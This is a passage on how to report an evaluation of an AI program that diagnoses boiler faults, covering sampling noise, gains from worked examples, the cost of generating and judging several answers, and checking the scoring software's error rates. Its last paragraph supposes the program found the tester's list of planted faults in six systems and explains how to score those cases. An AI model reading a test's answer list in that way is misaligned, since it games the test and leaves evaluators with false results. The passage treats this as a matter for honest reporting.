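With 200 systems in each row, chance could move the program's unscaled scores by up to seven points either way. The program does almost as well as experienced technicians on familiar boilers, but much worse on the new one. Ten worked examples raise its score on the new boiler by 18 points, compared with nine for each group of people. Chollet would focus most on that gain, but would also ask how much the program already knew about similar boilers. A defender of the evaluation thesis would look first at the judging scores.

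The report should also include costs. Suppose each diagnosis costs $0.40 and each judgment $0.10. The program could write ten diagnoses for each fault in the new boiler, judge them all and keep the best, which would cost $5.00 per fault. If this raised its score from 37% to 52%, the report should give both scores with their costs. Readers could then see how much the program can improve its answers by judging them, and how much that costs.

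The tester should also test the scoring software, for example by giving it 50 correct diagnoses in unusual wording and 50 wrong ones that sound convincing. If the software rejects four of the correct diagnoses and accepts one of the wrong ones, its error rates are 8% and 2%. Readers would then know that the program being tested may be somewhat better than its generating scores suggest, especially if it often uses unusual wording.

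Finally, the report should describe the harness and any cheating. If the program could consult its notes from earlier repairs, the people taking the test should have been able to consult theirs. If the program found the tester's list of planted faults in six of the 200 familiar systems, the report could count those six systems as failures, as the 79% in the table does, and add that counting them as successes would give 82%.
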